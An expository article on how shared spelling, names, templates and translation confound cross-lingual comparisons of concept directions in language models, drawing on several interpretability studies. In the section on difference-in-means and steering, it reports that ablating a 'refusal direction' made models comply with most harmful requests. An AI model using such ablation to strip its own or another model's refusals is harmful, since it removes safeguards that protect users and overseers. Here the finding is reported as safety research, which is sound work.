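# Surface confounds in cross-lingual comparisons of concept directions

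## How surface features enter a concept direction

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and most learn from many languages. They represent each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers have found that many concepts, such as a topic, an emotion or the harmfulness of a request, correspond roughly to fixed directions in the space of activations. The vectors that represent these concepts are called concept directions. Researchers usually obtain one by contrasting texts that have the concept with texts that lack it, and they use it to detect the concept or to make a model express it more or less.

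A multilingual model might represent a concept such as anger once for all languages or separately in each. Researchers commonly investigate this by extracting a direction for the concept in several languages and comparing the results. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for the refusal of harmful requests in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They found nearly parallel directions and concluded that refusal works the same way in every language in which the models refuse reliably.

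Directions for a concept in two languages can look more or less alike because of surface confounds, which are properties of the written form or the data rather than of the concept. For example, an English and a Dutch sentence about ballet share the word "ballet" as well as a subject. One set of texts may also be a translation of the other, with the same examples in the same order. How much of a measured similarity comes from surface confounds depends on how the direction is built.

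### From text to activations

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into subword tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model treats as single units. The tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary built from mostly English text, so it tends to keep common English words whole and split words from other languages. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, counted tokens for about seventy words in five languages. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average was 1.39 tokens per word in English, 1.80 in Mandarin and 2.12 in German.

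Each token has its own starting vector, the embedding. The network updates this vector layer by layer, mixing in information from earlier tokens. Here, x(t) denotes the activation recorded from text t at a chosen layer and token position. In current models, it has thousands of coordinates.

All languages use the same embedding table. The token or tokens for "ballet" start from the same vectors in English and Dutch sentences, whereas the Mandarin 芭蕾 starts from different vectors. Shared spelling therefore affects the activations before the model has computed anything about meaning, and experiments are needed to measure how much of this effect remains in the middle layers. For this reason, Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A Serbian sentence in one script shares no tokens with the same sentence in the other. Two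 texts or languages form a script-disjoint pair if they use different scripts and their words share almost no tokens.

The read-out position is where the researcher records activations. Karne took the last token of each sentence. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, averaged over all the tokens of a model's answer. Wang and colleagues recorded at the chat template, the fixed markers that surround a user's message in a chat model's input and are identical in every language. An average over all tokens includes the activations at each shared word. A shared word affects the activation at a template token only through information the model has carried forward from that word.

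### Difference-in-means

The usual recipe starts from a contrast set, two groups of texts of which D₊ has the concept and D₋ lacks it. The researcher averages the activations over each group and subtracts:

μ₊ = (1/n₊) Σ x(t) over the texts t in D₊

μ₋ = (1/n₋) Σ x(t) over the texts t in D₋

d = μ₊ − μ₋

This is the difference-in-means. Dividing d by its length gives the unit vector e = d / ‖d‖, which keeps only the direction. *Selective Steering* (2026) states the formula in this general form, for any feature that a prompt can have or lack. In the refusal study, D₊ held 128 harmful instructions and D₋ held 128 harmless ones, separately for each of 14 languages. This produced one candidate vector for every layer and template position, and Wang and colleagues kept the one whose removal reduced refusals the most.

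The method has a simple justification. If every text with the concept differs from a counterpart without it by the same vector v*, the mean difference is exactly v*, whatever else the texts contain. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) finds that other methods often fail to recover v* even in this ideal case. The first principal component of the differences, for example, is undefined when all the differences are equal. Real contrast sets depart from this ideal, and surface confounds enter the mean difference through these departures.

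### Cosine similarity and transfer

The cheapest test of whether two languages share a direction is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(d_A, d_B) = (d_A · d_B) / (‖d_A‖ ‖d_B‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions have a cosine very near 0, so even 0.4 is far from chance. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted vectors for recognising emotions separately from English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The cosines between languages were 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B, which the paper interprets as a sign that the languages share one representation.

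The other test is transfer. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies an activation by a direction, e · x(t), and compares the result with a threshold; the researcher builds it in language A and counts its correct answers in language B. Steering uses the direction to change the model's behaviour instead. Adding it pushes the model toward the concept, and ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

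addition: x′ = x + α e

ablation: x′ = x − (e · x) e

Here α sets the strength of the push. When Wang and colleagues ablated the English refusal direction, gemma-2-9B-it complied with 87% of harmful requests in Yoruba, up from 57%.

Some experiments compare languages without any direction. In activation patching the researcher replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another run and observes how the output changes. Others use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that splits a model's activations into a great many components, few of them active at a time. Each component is an SAE feature. If F₁ and F₂ are the sets of features active on two texts, their Jaccard similarity is the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union:

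J = |F₁ ∩ F₂| / |F₁ ∪ F₂|

Two texts with 60 active features each and 40 in common have a Jaccard similarity of J = 40/80 = 0.5. Such scores should be compared with a baseline, because in Karne's data even pairs of unrelated Serbian sentences, one in each script, scored about 0.28.

A probe's accuracy should be compared with the surface floor, which is the score that a predictor using only the wording of the texts reaches on the same test. If counting words gives 78% accuracy in language B, a transferred probe with 80% accuracy improves on the floor by only 2 percentage points.

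### One cosine, two explanations

The weakness of the cosine test shows in a small model of what a direction contains. Let the direction in language A be

d_A = c + s + u_A

where c is the concept as both languages represent it, s is the surface part that both contrast sets have in common, and u_A is specific to language A. For language B, likewise, d_B = c + s + u_B. Take all these parts as orthogonal, u_A and u_B included, and write C, S and U for the squared lengths of c, s and the language-specific part (equal in the two languages, for simplicity). The shared parts multiply to C + S, everything else multiplies to zero, and

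cos(d_A, d_B) = (C + S) / (C + S + U)

| Contents of each direction | C, S, U | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| concept, surface part, language-specific part | 1, 1, 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| surface part removed | 1, 0, 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| concept removed | 0, 1, 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

A cosine of 0.5 may come entirely from the concept or entirely from surface features. The formula contains C and S only as a sum, so measuring the cosine more precisely cannot separate them. Schut and colleagues found cosines of about 0.8 between directions for the same topic in different languages. By this formula, about four fifths of the squared length is common to the two languages, and any split of that share between concept and spelling is consistent with the cosine.

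Probe transfer has the same problem. If a researcher applies d_A to texts in language B, the gap between the average scores of the two groups is d_A · d_B, which is again C + S. The gap is 1 whether the directions contain only the concept or only the surface part. Removing the surface imbalance from the language B texts reduces the gap to C, which is zero for a probe that relied only on spelling. Most controls in this literature are ways to remove that imbalance.

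Surface features are less likely to confound steering results when the outcome is unrelated to the shared words. Pushing a model along a spelling feature, for example, should not make it refuse a request. Wang and colleagues also checked whether arbitrary vectors have the same effect as the chosen one. Ablating the chosen English vector cut one model's refusal rate from 0.99 to 0.02, while ablating two other difference vectors, from other layers and positions, left it at 1.0 and 0.55. The vector that gave 0.55 also damaged the model, whose score on a science-question benchmark fell from 52.4 to 32.8. Steering is weaker evidence when the outcome is itself a word. Schut and colleagues counted steering toward a topic as successful when the generated sentence contained the target word and did not collapse into repetition. For a word such as "ballet", which is spelled the same in Dutch and English,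 a push toward the English spelling would be enough.

The additive model is an idealisation. If c and s overlap, a cross term enters the formula, and the boundary between concept and surface becomes partly a matter of convention. There is some evidence that addition is a fair approximation. Schut and colleagues treated the activation for "the capital of Canada is" as a part for Ottawa plus a part for English, and the activation for its Dutch counterpart as the same Ottawa part plus a part for Dutch. When they blended the activations of two languages in varying proportions, the accuracy of the answers in most models lay between the accuracies for the two languages. The English and Dutch versions share the spelling "Ottawa", which is a surface confound, but the experiment also included Mandarin.

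### What cancels in the subtraction

A surface feature that occurs in the texts does not necessarily occur in the direction, because difference-in-means subtracts. Let y be 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the rest, and let f be 1 for texts with some surface feature, such as a particular name. Suppose the activation is

x(t) = b + y c + f w + y f m

where b is common to all the texts, w is the effect of the surface feature, and m is an interaction, an extra effect that arises only when feature and concept occur together. If the feature occurs in a share p₊ of the texts with the concept and a share p₋ of those without, subtracting the two means gives

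d = c + (p₊ − p₋) w + p₊ m

The common part b cancels, along with everything that marks all the texts as Dutch or Thai. The resulting cancellation rule is that a shared token, name or translation habit enters the direction only if it is distributed unequally between the two halves of the contrast set or interacts with the concept.

In a contrast set for politeness, every request might have a polite and a rude version, with the name "Anna" opening half the requests in each version. Then p₊ = p₋ = 0.5, and the name cancels unless it interacts with politeness, even though it is the same token in English, Dutch and French. A direction for the topic of ballet might subtract sentences without the word "ballet" from sentences that contain it. Here p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0, so the full effect of the word form stays in the direction, and it is the same in all three languages. Balancing cannot remove this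 effect, because the word is how the topic appears in the text. A researcher can only change the language pair, for instance to English and Mandarin, which write the word differently.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of an unequal distribution in English texts, with topic as the unwanted feature. For ten concepts, they built a balanced set of texts and another of the same size in which about 90% of the examples came from a single group of topics. They computed directions with a close variant of difference-in-means that subtracts the average of all the class means. On the skewed set, the direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of the unwanted topic, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic component brought the score back to 0.583, so the contamination accounts for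 the loss. The imbalance was extreme and deliberate, but the result shows that a direction can mostly represent something other than the concept it is named for.

The unwanted feature can also be an answer label. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies vectors that contrast a model's successes with its failures at judging whether one sentence follows from another. When most of the failures are in one class, the vector is close to the difference between the "entailment" and "contradiction" labels. The paper lists balancing both pools by class as one remedy. When a dataset has matched alternatives for the same input, contrasting them also reduces this kind of contamination, according to *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026).

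Interactions are harder to detect because counting features in the two halves of the contrast set does not reveal them. The clearest example is a prompt template, which appears in both halves, so its main effect cancels. But across 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, *From Stories to Features* (2026) found that changing the prompt format moves the concept vectors, largely together. Ten principal components account for 71 to 75% of the displacement, compared with 0.2 to 0.3% if the movements were random. Concept directions from two languages that use the same template may therefore share a component that comes from the template.

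Some vectors are computed without subtraction, so the rule does not keep surface features out of them. A function vector, for example, is a sum of the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that function vectors in Llama 3.1 70B cluster by question format rather than by concept, with a mean cosine of 0.90 within a format. A cosine of 0.94 between emotion vectors from two languages is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the cosine between vectors for different tasks in the same prompt format.

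### The common confounds

The following features are the ones most likely to be common to two languages' contrast sets.

- Shared subwords: languages with overlapping vocabulary reuse the same tokens, including word stems and endings.
- Cognates are words similar in form and meaning through common origin, such as English "cold" and Dutch "koud", and they may share some tokens or none, depending on where the tokenizer cuts; interlingual homographs are words with the same spelling in two languages, whether they mean the same ("water" in English and Dutch) or not (Dutch "slim" means clever), and they normally share all their tokens.
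- Names of people, places and companies pass almost unchanged between languages that use the same alphabet.
- Digits and much punctuation stay the same even when the script changes, so they can link English with Russian or Japanese.
- Script decides whether words can share tokens at all, and romanization, the writing of a language in Latin letters when its usual script is another, can bring shared tokens back.
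- Shared templates put the same markers or the same sentence frame around the items in every language.
- Translated items are the normal source of parallel data, the same items in several languages, and they copy every accident of the original selection into each language.
- Translationese is the set of features that mark a text as a translation, and native-authored data, which people first wrote in the language under study, is free of it.

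The cancellation rule applies to every entry, including translated items. Wang and colleagues took their harmful instructions from collections of attack prompts and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, and translated both with Google Translate. If the English collections differ in length or phrasing as well as in harmfulness, translation can carry that difference into the other 13 languages, where it would add to s in each one.

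### Confounds that lower the similarity

All the features in the list can raise the cosine between two concept directions. Other properties of the data lower it, and a researcher who ignores them may conclude that a model has separate concepts for each language when the low cosine comes from the texts.

Uneven tokenization is one way surface features enter a concept direction. With the Mixtral-8x22B tokenizer, the words that Schut and colleagues counted average 1.31 tokens in English and 3.52 in Mandarin. An average over all tokens then includes many fragments that carry little meaning, which may shrink the concept's share of the vector. Yoo and colleagues found a similar pattern for the "assistant axis", the difference between a model's default assistant answers and its answers while playing a role. In Qwen3-32B, the cosine between the English axis and another language's axis averaged 0.743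 over 30 languages, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Languages that needed more tokens per character tended to have lower cosines, with a rank correlation of −0.875.

Languages that break into many tokens also have little text on the web, and this could explain the pattern too. Yoo and colleagues therefore included both tokenization and each language's share of web pages in one regression. Both remained significant predictors of the cosine, so fragmentation seems to contribute separately, as far as a correlation across 30 languages can show. Chance variation explains little of the Swahili result, since two independent extractions of the Swahili axis agreed at 0.886, far above 0.378. Noise of this size does lower every cosine somewhat, but corrections for it exist. Chinese is an exception, with abundant text but a cosine with English of only 0.621, the lowest of the well-resourced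 languages. One explanation Yoo and colleagues consider is a real difference in how the model represents its assistant role in Chinese.

Poor translation instead weakens the concept's part of the direction. If a translator softens half the harmful requests, the harmful and harmless groups move closer together. Suppose that in language B only half the length of c survives, while s and u_B stay at length 1. The cosine falls from 0.67 to 1.5 / √(3 × 2.25) = 0.58, although the model's concept has not changed. Wang and colleagues checked their translations by translating them back into English. Dutch scored 91.4 out of 100 for similarity in meaning, and Yoruba scored 72.4. Such scores can miss errors. In one German item in their data, the English command to create a campaign became an infinitive clause with no main verb, "to start a campaign". No human checked the GPT-5.6 Sol translations used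 for the assistant axis, so some of the low cosines in languages with little text may come from the prompts.

Surface features can raise and lower cosines in the same experiment. Yoo and colleagues compared the assistant axis with SAE features, and one feature was among the ten closest to the role-playing end in all 31 languages. Another model, which saw mostly English examples, described it as "numeric year/date tokens", and this description may be wrong. If it is right, digits are a shared surface part that raises the same cosines that uneven tokenization lowers. These effects can cancel in the additive model. A shared surface part of squared length 1 and a doubled language-specific part give (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.5, the same cosine as two clean directions with C = 1 and U = 1.

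## Topic vectors in five languages and the words they share

Schut and colleagues obtained their cosine of about 0.8 from topic vectors in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. About a fifth of their Dutch and French topic words are spelled the same as the English ones, and none of the Mandarin words are. Their data therefore allow a rough estimate of how much of the similarity shared words can explain.

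### The sentences and the vectors

The dataset has 72 target words, such as "animal", "ballet" and "thermodynamics". Each word has 10 sentences and 10 prompts in every language. The sentences contain the word and are used to compute vectors. The prompts are unfinished sentences that the word could complete, though other words could too. For example, "She took a" can continue with "bus" or "walk".

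OpenAI's GPT-4o generated all of this text, and native speakers reviewed and corrected it. The five versions are not translations of one another. In the examples for "animal", the English sentence is about the species in a zoo, the French one about a lion on the savanna and the Mandarin one about wild animals in a forest. Chance features of the English sentences are therefore not copied into the other languages, as they would be in parallel data. But because one model generated everything, the same settings and sentence patterns may be overrepresented in all five languages. The word list also contains errors that lower the cosine. The Dutch "drinken" appears among the French words for "drink", and the French entries for "land" include "atterrir", a verb used for landing a plane.

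A topic vector is a difference-in-means whose contrast set depends on the word. For paired words such as "good" and "bad", Schut and colleagues subtracted the mean for sentences containing one word from the mean for sentences containing the other. For a word like "thermodynamics", they subtracted the mean for a general set of sentences. They also computed language vectors, for example Dutch minus English. By the cancellation rule, a topic vector should keep information about the topic word's spelling but not about the language in general. But adding the corresponding language vector made topic vectors from different languages more similar, so the language does not seem to cancel completely. This suggests an interaction between topic and language.

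### What identical spelling can add to the cosine

Schut and colleagues counted 14 words out of 75 with the same form in English and Dutch, 16 in English and French, and none in English and German or in English and Mandarin. The German zero is misleading because German capitalises every noun, and the count apparently treats a capital letter as a difference. Thirteen of the German target words, including "Bank", "Film", "Hand" and "Taxi", differ from English only in capitalisation.

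Suppose that the 75 English–Dutch cosines average 0.8 and that all 14 words with the same spelling reach the maximum of 1. The other 61 words must then average

(0.8 × 75 − 14) / 61 = 0.75

The result for French is also 0.75. Identical words can therefore raise the average by about 0.05, so something else must explain most of the similarity. The effect of partial overlap is harder to bound. For example, the Dutch words "informatie", "politie" and "supermarkt" begin like their English counterparts and may share a token with them.

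Mandarin would be a more informative test, because its words share neither whole forms nor beginnings with English words. Schut and colleagues give one approximate figure for all the languages and plot the individual pairs layer by layer, but they don't state a separate value for Mandarin. Under the additive model, the expected gap depends on how much of the shared part is spelling. Take a cosine of 0.8 between two Latin-script languages, with C + S = 0.8 and U = 0.2. If a quarter of the shared part is spelling, then C = 0.6, and a Mandarin vector without the spelling part would have a cosine of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 with the English one. If half of it is spelling, the cosine falls to 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. A Mandarin cosine of 0.75 could easily be included in a single figure of "approximately 0.8", but 0.67 probably could not.

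### Why English vectors steer best

In the steering experiment, Schut and colleagues gave a model a prompt in one language and added two vectors to its activations: a topic vector computed in any of the five languages, and a language vector for the desired output language. They chose the steering strengths on five held-out words and reported the best layers. English topic vectors generally worked best, even when both prompt and output were in another language, and were the least sensitive to the choice of layer. Schut and colleagues conclude that the representation is not universal, because if it were, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

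Shared spelling does not explain this advantage well. When the prompt is in Dutch and the topic is "taxi", the Dutch and English vectors push toward the same written word, so both benefit. Such words should narrow the gap between the two vectors. In Mandarin, a push toward the English spelling does not produce the target word.

The English vectors may still do better because they are better estimates of a direction that all the languages use, rather than because the model represents topics in English. Llama-3.1-70B's tokenizer keeps 55 of the 75 English words whole, compared with 19 in Dutch and 17 in German, so the English vectors may be cleaner. Some of the original Dutch sentences were also odd. One described a bouquet full of "levendige" (lively) roses, and it took a native speaker to notice.

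### The homograph control for English routing

The paper's other evidence for an English-centred representation comes from the logit lens, which applies a model's final decoding step to its intermediate activations to show which word each layer is closest to. While Llama-3.1-70B was writing a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" in English before the French words appeared. Schut and colleagues call this English routing.

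To measure routing, the researchers had each model generate 720 sentences and checked whether an English equivalent of each generated word appeared among the decoded words. GPT-4o scored the best match from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (exact translation), and a score of 4 or more counted as routing. The researchers checked 100 of these judgments by hand.

Homographs are a surface confound for this measure. If a model writes the Dutch word "water" and the lens shows "water", the decoded word could be either English or Dutch. Schut and colleagues therefore shaded the part of each bar in their chart that homographs could explain. The whole bar is an upper bound on routing through English, because it includes every homograph, and the unshaded part is a lower bound, because it includes none. The control covers only words with exactly the same form, so a decoded fragment such as "inform" could still be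 counted as English when the model is about to write the Dutch "informatie".

Mandarin provides a check, since a word written in Chinese characters cannot be a homograph of an English one. The share of generated Mandarin words that passed through English was 71% in Gemma-2-27b, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. In Llama, the shares for Dutch, French and German were 51%, 57% and 58%, about the same as for Mandarin, so identical spelling is not the main source of English routing, at least in that model. The order of the models also fits an explanation based on training data, since Gemma was trained mostly on English and Aya on 23 languages, including Chinese.

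English routing also affects how to interpret the cosine of 0.8. The shared part c in the additive model could be a language-independent concept, or it could be the activation for the English word, which the model would reach from every language, including Mandarin. Comparing languages with no shared script removes spelling overlap but does not distinguish these two possibilities.

### Counting concepts with the same form

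A year earlier, Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, measured similarity between languages for a much larger vocabulary. They took 4,397 noun concepts from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, using only concepts with entries in the English, French, Romanian, Basque, Finnish, Japanese and Thai versions. They fed each word to a model and recorded one activation vector per concept, without subtracting anything. For each of the 1,397 test concepts, they found the English vector nearest to the concept's vector in another language and counted how often it belonged to the same concept. Random guessing would succeed less than 0.1% of the time.

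If a concept is written the same way in French and English, the model receives identical input and returns identical vectors. A hit is then nearly certain and gives no evidence about meaning. Of 4,397 concepts, Peng and Søgaard counted 653 with the same form as in English for French, 449 for Romanian, 243 for Basque and 172 for Finnish. They found similar proportions in the test set and considered these proportions quite limited.

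Whether the proportions are small depends on the model, so the table compares them with the scores of the 13-billion-parameter Aya-101 and of BLOOMZ-1B7, which is about an eighth the size. The "different form" columns are calculated from the published scores by assuming that every concept with the same form was a hit and removing it.

| Language | Same form as English | Aya-101, all concepts | Aya-101, different form | BLOOMZ-1B7, all concepts | BLOOMZ-1B7, different form |
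|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 14.9% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 24.3% | 11.1% |
| Romanian | 10.2% | 46.0% | 39.8% | 14.2% | 4.4% |
| Basque | 5.5% | 34.9% | 31.0% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Finnish | 3.9% | 39.1% | 36.6% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| Japanese | not counted | 42.0% | 42.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Thai | not counted | 38.0% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In BLOOMZ-1B7, identical word forms account for more than half of the hits in all four Latin-script languages and about three quarters in Finnish. The model had one hit among 1,397 concepts in Japanese and none in Thai. Seen alone, its French score of 24% could be mistaken for evidence of a modest shared concept space, but most of those hits compare a word with itself.

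Aya-101, by contrast, matched 42% of the Japanese concepts and 38% of the Thai ones without help from shared forms, both higher than its score for Basque, which uses the Latin alphabet. Shared forms do explain much of the French lead over Japanese, which shrinks from 12 points to 4 when they are removed. Some of the remaining 4 points may come from cognates such as "lézard" and "lizard", which are not counted as identical forms. The Japanese loanword リザード also sounds like "lizard" but shares no letters with it.

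The absence of shared forms does not by itself determine a score. Llama-2-13B matched 24% of the Japanese concepts, compared with 21% of the Romanian ones and only 0.9% of the Thai ones. How well a model has learned a language probably matters more here than script. BLOOMZ-1B7's zeros may likewise reflect poor knowledge of Japanese and Thai rather than a lack of shared concepts.

Peng and Søgaard also fitted a rotation that maps one language's vectors onto the English ones, and they estimated a ceiling by including the test concepts in the fit. For Llama-2-13B the ceiling was above 90% in every language, which they interpret as a sign that the concept spaces have nearly the same shape. The Thai result casts doubt on this interpretation, because a rotation fitted on 3,000 Thai concepts matched only 0.4% of the held-out ones, even though the ceiling was 90%. A map with so many adjustable values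 can apparently fit the pairs used to train it without generalizing to new ones. The scores on held-out concepts are better evidence, and Aya-101's were 34% for Japanese and 32% for Thai, somewhat below its scores without a rotation.

### Same form, different meaning

Nearly all the words that Schut and colleagues set apart as homographs, such as "taxi", "menu" and "water", mean the same in both languages, so their vectors could be very similar whether a model uses meaning or only spelling. "Gift" distinguishes the two cases because the German word means poison. If the English and German vectors for "gift" are similar, the spelling must be responsible.

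A homograph of this kind can also be used to estimate how much of a cosine comes from spelling. In the additive model, words with the same form and meaning have a cosine of k = (C + S) / (C + S + U), and words with the same form but different meanings have a cosine of h = S / (S + U), where C, S and U are the contributions of shared meaning, shared spelling and language-specific content. Then (C + S) / U = k / (1 − k) and S / U = h / (1 − h), and dividing the second ratio by the first gives spelling's share of what the vectors in the first group have in common. If k = 0.8, that share is 0.25 / 4, or 6%, when h = 0.2, and 2.33 / 4, or 58%, when h = 0.7. The calculation assumes that spelling contributes equally in both groups. It also requires vectors from whole sentences, because an isolated "gift" is the same input in both languages.

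*Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty, 2025) is the most direct test of these words so far, but it examined models' answers and did not measure topic vectors. It used a design from research on bilingual people, who recognise cognates faster than other words and are slowed down by words with the same form and different meanings. Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty collected cognates, non-cognates (translations with different forms) and interlingual homographs for English paired with Spanish, French and German. Their definition of "homograph" is narrower than usual in requiring different meanings, but broader in allowing spellings that are merely close, such as English "blank" and Spanish "blanco".

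The word pairs can help separate the effects of form and meaning. Tanwar and colleagues computed the Jaccard similarity of the tokens in each pair, averaged over five models. It was 0.22 to 0.30 for cognates, 0.32 to 0.40 for homographs and 0.01 to 0.03 for non-cognates. A model that relied on shared tokens should therefore treat homographs as at least as similar in meaning as cognates.

In the first test, a model received eight labelled examples and then had to label a new pair of words as having the same meaning or not. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

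| Model | Cognates | Non-cognates | Homographs with different meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.4% | 65.1% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.6% | 72.5% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.2% | 71.6% | 29.1% |
| BLOOMZ-7B1 | 21.9% | 9.8% | 90% |

The first three models behave much like a rule that calls words synonyms if they look alike. When the spelling was identical, they classified every French and German cognate correctly but only 0 to 9% of the homographs. When the spelling was only similar, their accuracy on homographs rose to between 24% and 58%. Accuracy on one type of word means little without accuracy on the others. BLOOMZ scored 90% on homographs because it answered "different" to almost everything, which is also why it failed on cognates.

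A model could fail this test even if it had learned both meanings, because the question contains the same string twice, which could bias the model toward answering that the words match. The second test avoided this problem by naming the language and offering two definitions, one of them correct. For a homograph, the wrong definition was the word's meaning in the other language, so the options for the Spanish "embarazada" (pregnant) included a definition of "embarrassed". Llama-3.1 chose correctly for 72% of the Spanish homographs and 74% of the Spanish cognates. In French, the figures were 70% and 77%. Averaged over all five models and four languages, accuracy in the detailed results was about 56% for cognates, 58% for non-cognates and 56% for homographs. The paper's text gives about 70% for each type, which does not match its detailed results, but the differences between types are small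 in both.

A model's score on one of these tests barely predicts its score on the other, and Tanwar and colleagues conclude that the models judge word pairs by spelling instead of meaning. The first test is convincing evidence for this, but the second is weaker because many of its scores are close to guessing, where no type of word could show much of an advantage. All five models are also small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

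In a third test, Tanwar and colleagues placed homographs in sentences of the other language and asked Llama-3.1 what they meant. In one English sentence, a child received a colourful "balón", the Spanish word for a ball, where "balloon" would fit. The model gave French, German and Spanish words their English meaning in 69%, 60% and 66% of cases, which was reasonable because the English sentences called for it. When an English word appeared in a French, German or Spanish sentence that called for the other meaning, the model still chose the English one in 62% of cases. Sentence context alone therefore does not determine which meaning the model chooses, and the model favours English meanings.

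This complicates using homographs to measure how much of a cosine comes from spelling. If the English sense of "gift" becomes partly active while a model reads a German sentence about poison, the English and German vectors will be similar because of shared meaning as well as shared tokens. The value of h would then include the effect of that meaning and overstate the share due to spelling alone.

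## Place names and other entities in tests of factual and truth directions

Researchers can delete homographs such as "gift" from a word list, but names are harder to avoid in tests of factual knowledge because most facts concern a named person, place or organisation. Many names keep their spelling across languages that use the Latin alphabet. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) gives models claims in eight languages. In these claims, "Wyoming" has the same form in English, Portuguese, Polish, German and Turkish, and "Colorado" changes only in Polish, to "Kolorado". Country names vary more. Croatia is "Croácia" in Portuguese, "Chorwacja" in Polish, "Kroatien" in German and "Hırvatistan" in Turkish.

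Test data can make names look more uniform than they are. The Polish claims come from templates that insert every name in its dictionary form, as in "z Bułgaria" (with Bulgaria) instead of the correct "z Bułgarią". The same tokens may therefore recur more often in the test than in ordinary Polish text.

The answer to a factual prompt is also often a name. A model that has learned from English text to continue "the capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa" can give the same answer to the French prompt, in which "Canada" is unchanged and "capitale" differs from the English word by one letter. The model could therefore answer correctly without having connected anything in French to the city.

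The spelling of a place name can even help predict the place's location. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from Llama-2's activations on their names. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same coordinates from spelling alone, by counting the sequences of two to four characters in each name. For places around the world, spelling explained 61% of the variance, compared with 88% for the probe on the 7-billion-parameter model and 91% for the probe on the 70-billion-parameter model. For places in New York City, spelling explained 33%, and the two probes explained 22% and 36%, respectively. The world probes therefore use information beyond the spelling, but the New York results do not clearly show that the probes there do. A probe that relied on spelling would also work in other Latin-script languages wherever the names stay the same.

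### Blending two versions of a capital city

Identical names affect the interpolation experiment by Schut and colleagues at several points. They asked models for the capital of a country in two languages and blended the two activations:

h(α) = α h(hoofdstad van Canada) + (1 − α) h(capital of Canada)

The model then continued from the blend, and Schut and colleagues counted its answer as correct if it named the city in either language. The prompts included instructions because without them the models often described the city instead of naming it, as in "the capital of Canada is beautiful". Blending changed accuracy little, which Schut and colleagues take as evidence that the languages share a representation of the fact.

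"Ottawa" is the same string in English, German, Dutch and French, so for these languages the result is close to guaranteed if the activations are blended near the end of the network. There, each next token's score is a nearly linear function of the activation, so blending two activations also blends their scores. If "Ottawa" has the highest score for both prompts, it has the highest score for every mixture of their activations, whatever else the activations contain.

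Vienna is a harder case, because its Dutch name is "Wenen". The following scores are invented:

| Candidate | English prompt | Dutch prompt | Equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Wenen | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| an unrelated word | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Each prompt alone produces the right city, but the blend produces the unrelated word. A correct answer from the blend is therefore informative for Vienna but almost uninformative for Ottawa. The argument is weaker in earlier layers because the rest of the network is not linear, but identical answer tokens probably still make a correct answer more likely.

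Identical names also limit what the experiment can show about the language of the answer. Schut and colleagues found that the models most often answered in English. This preference can be detected only for cities whose names differ between languages, because an answer such as "Ottawa" is the same in English and Dutch.

The same study located the facts by causal tracing. The researchers added noise to the embedding of the country name until the model no longer gave the capital, then restored the clean activation at one layer and position at a time to see which restorations brought the answer back. The important layers were similar in every language. This is weak evidence for shared facts, because the model could store a separate copy of a fact for each language at the same depth. For "Canada", which is the same word in English, Dutch and French, one would also expect similar traces because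 the input is similar.

Schut and colleagues blended Mandarin with other languages in all four models. These pairs are the most informative part of the experiment because the Mandarin name for Ottawa, 渥太华, shares no characters with the English one. Identical spelling can't explain success on the English-Mandarin pairs, but the English half of a blend might be enough to produce "Ottawa", which would count as correct. A useful control would blend the English prompt about Canada with a Mandarin prompt about something else. If accuracy stayed as high, the Mandarin version of the fact would have contributed nothing. Even if accuracy fell, the Mandarin activation might contain the city's English name rather than a language-independent representation of the city, since these models pass many Mandarin words through English.

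### Factual consistency and shared subwords

Earlier work on factual knowledge compared answers instead of activations. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) tests whether a model gives the same answer, right or wrong, to the same question in different languages. Its dataset, BMLAMA, has one version with 6,792 questions in 17 languages and another with 3,070 questions in 53. Each question comes with about ten candidate answers, which the model ranks by probability.

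Their measure, RankC, compares the rankings from two languages. For a question with N candidates, P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two languages have in common, and the consistency of the question is

consist = Σ w(j) P@j, with w(j) = e^(N−j) / Σ e^(N−k)

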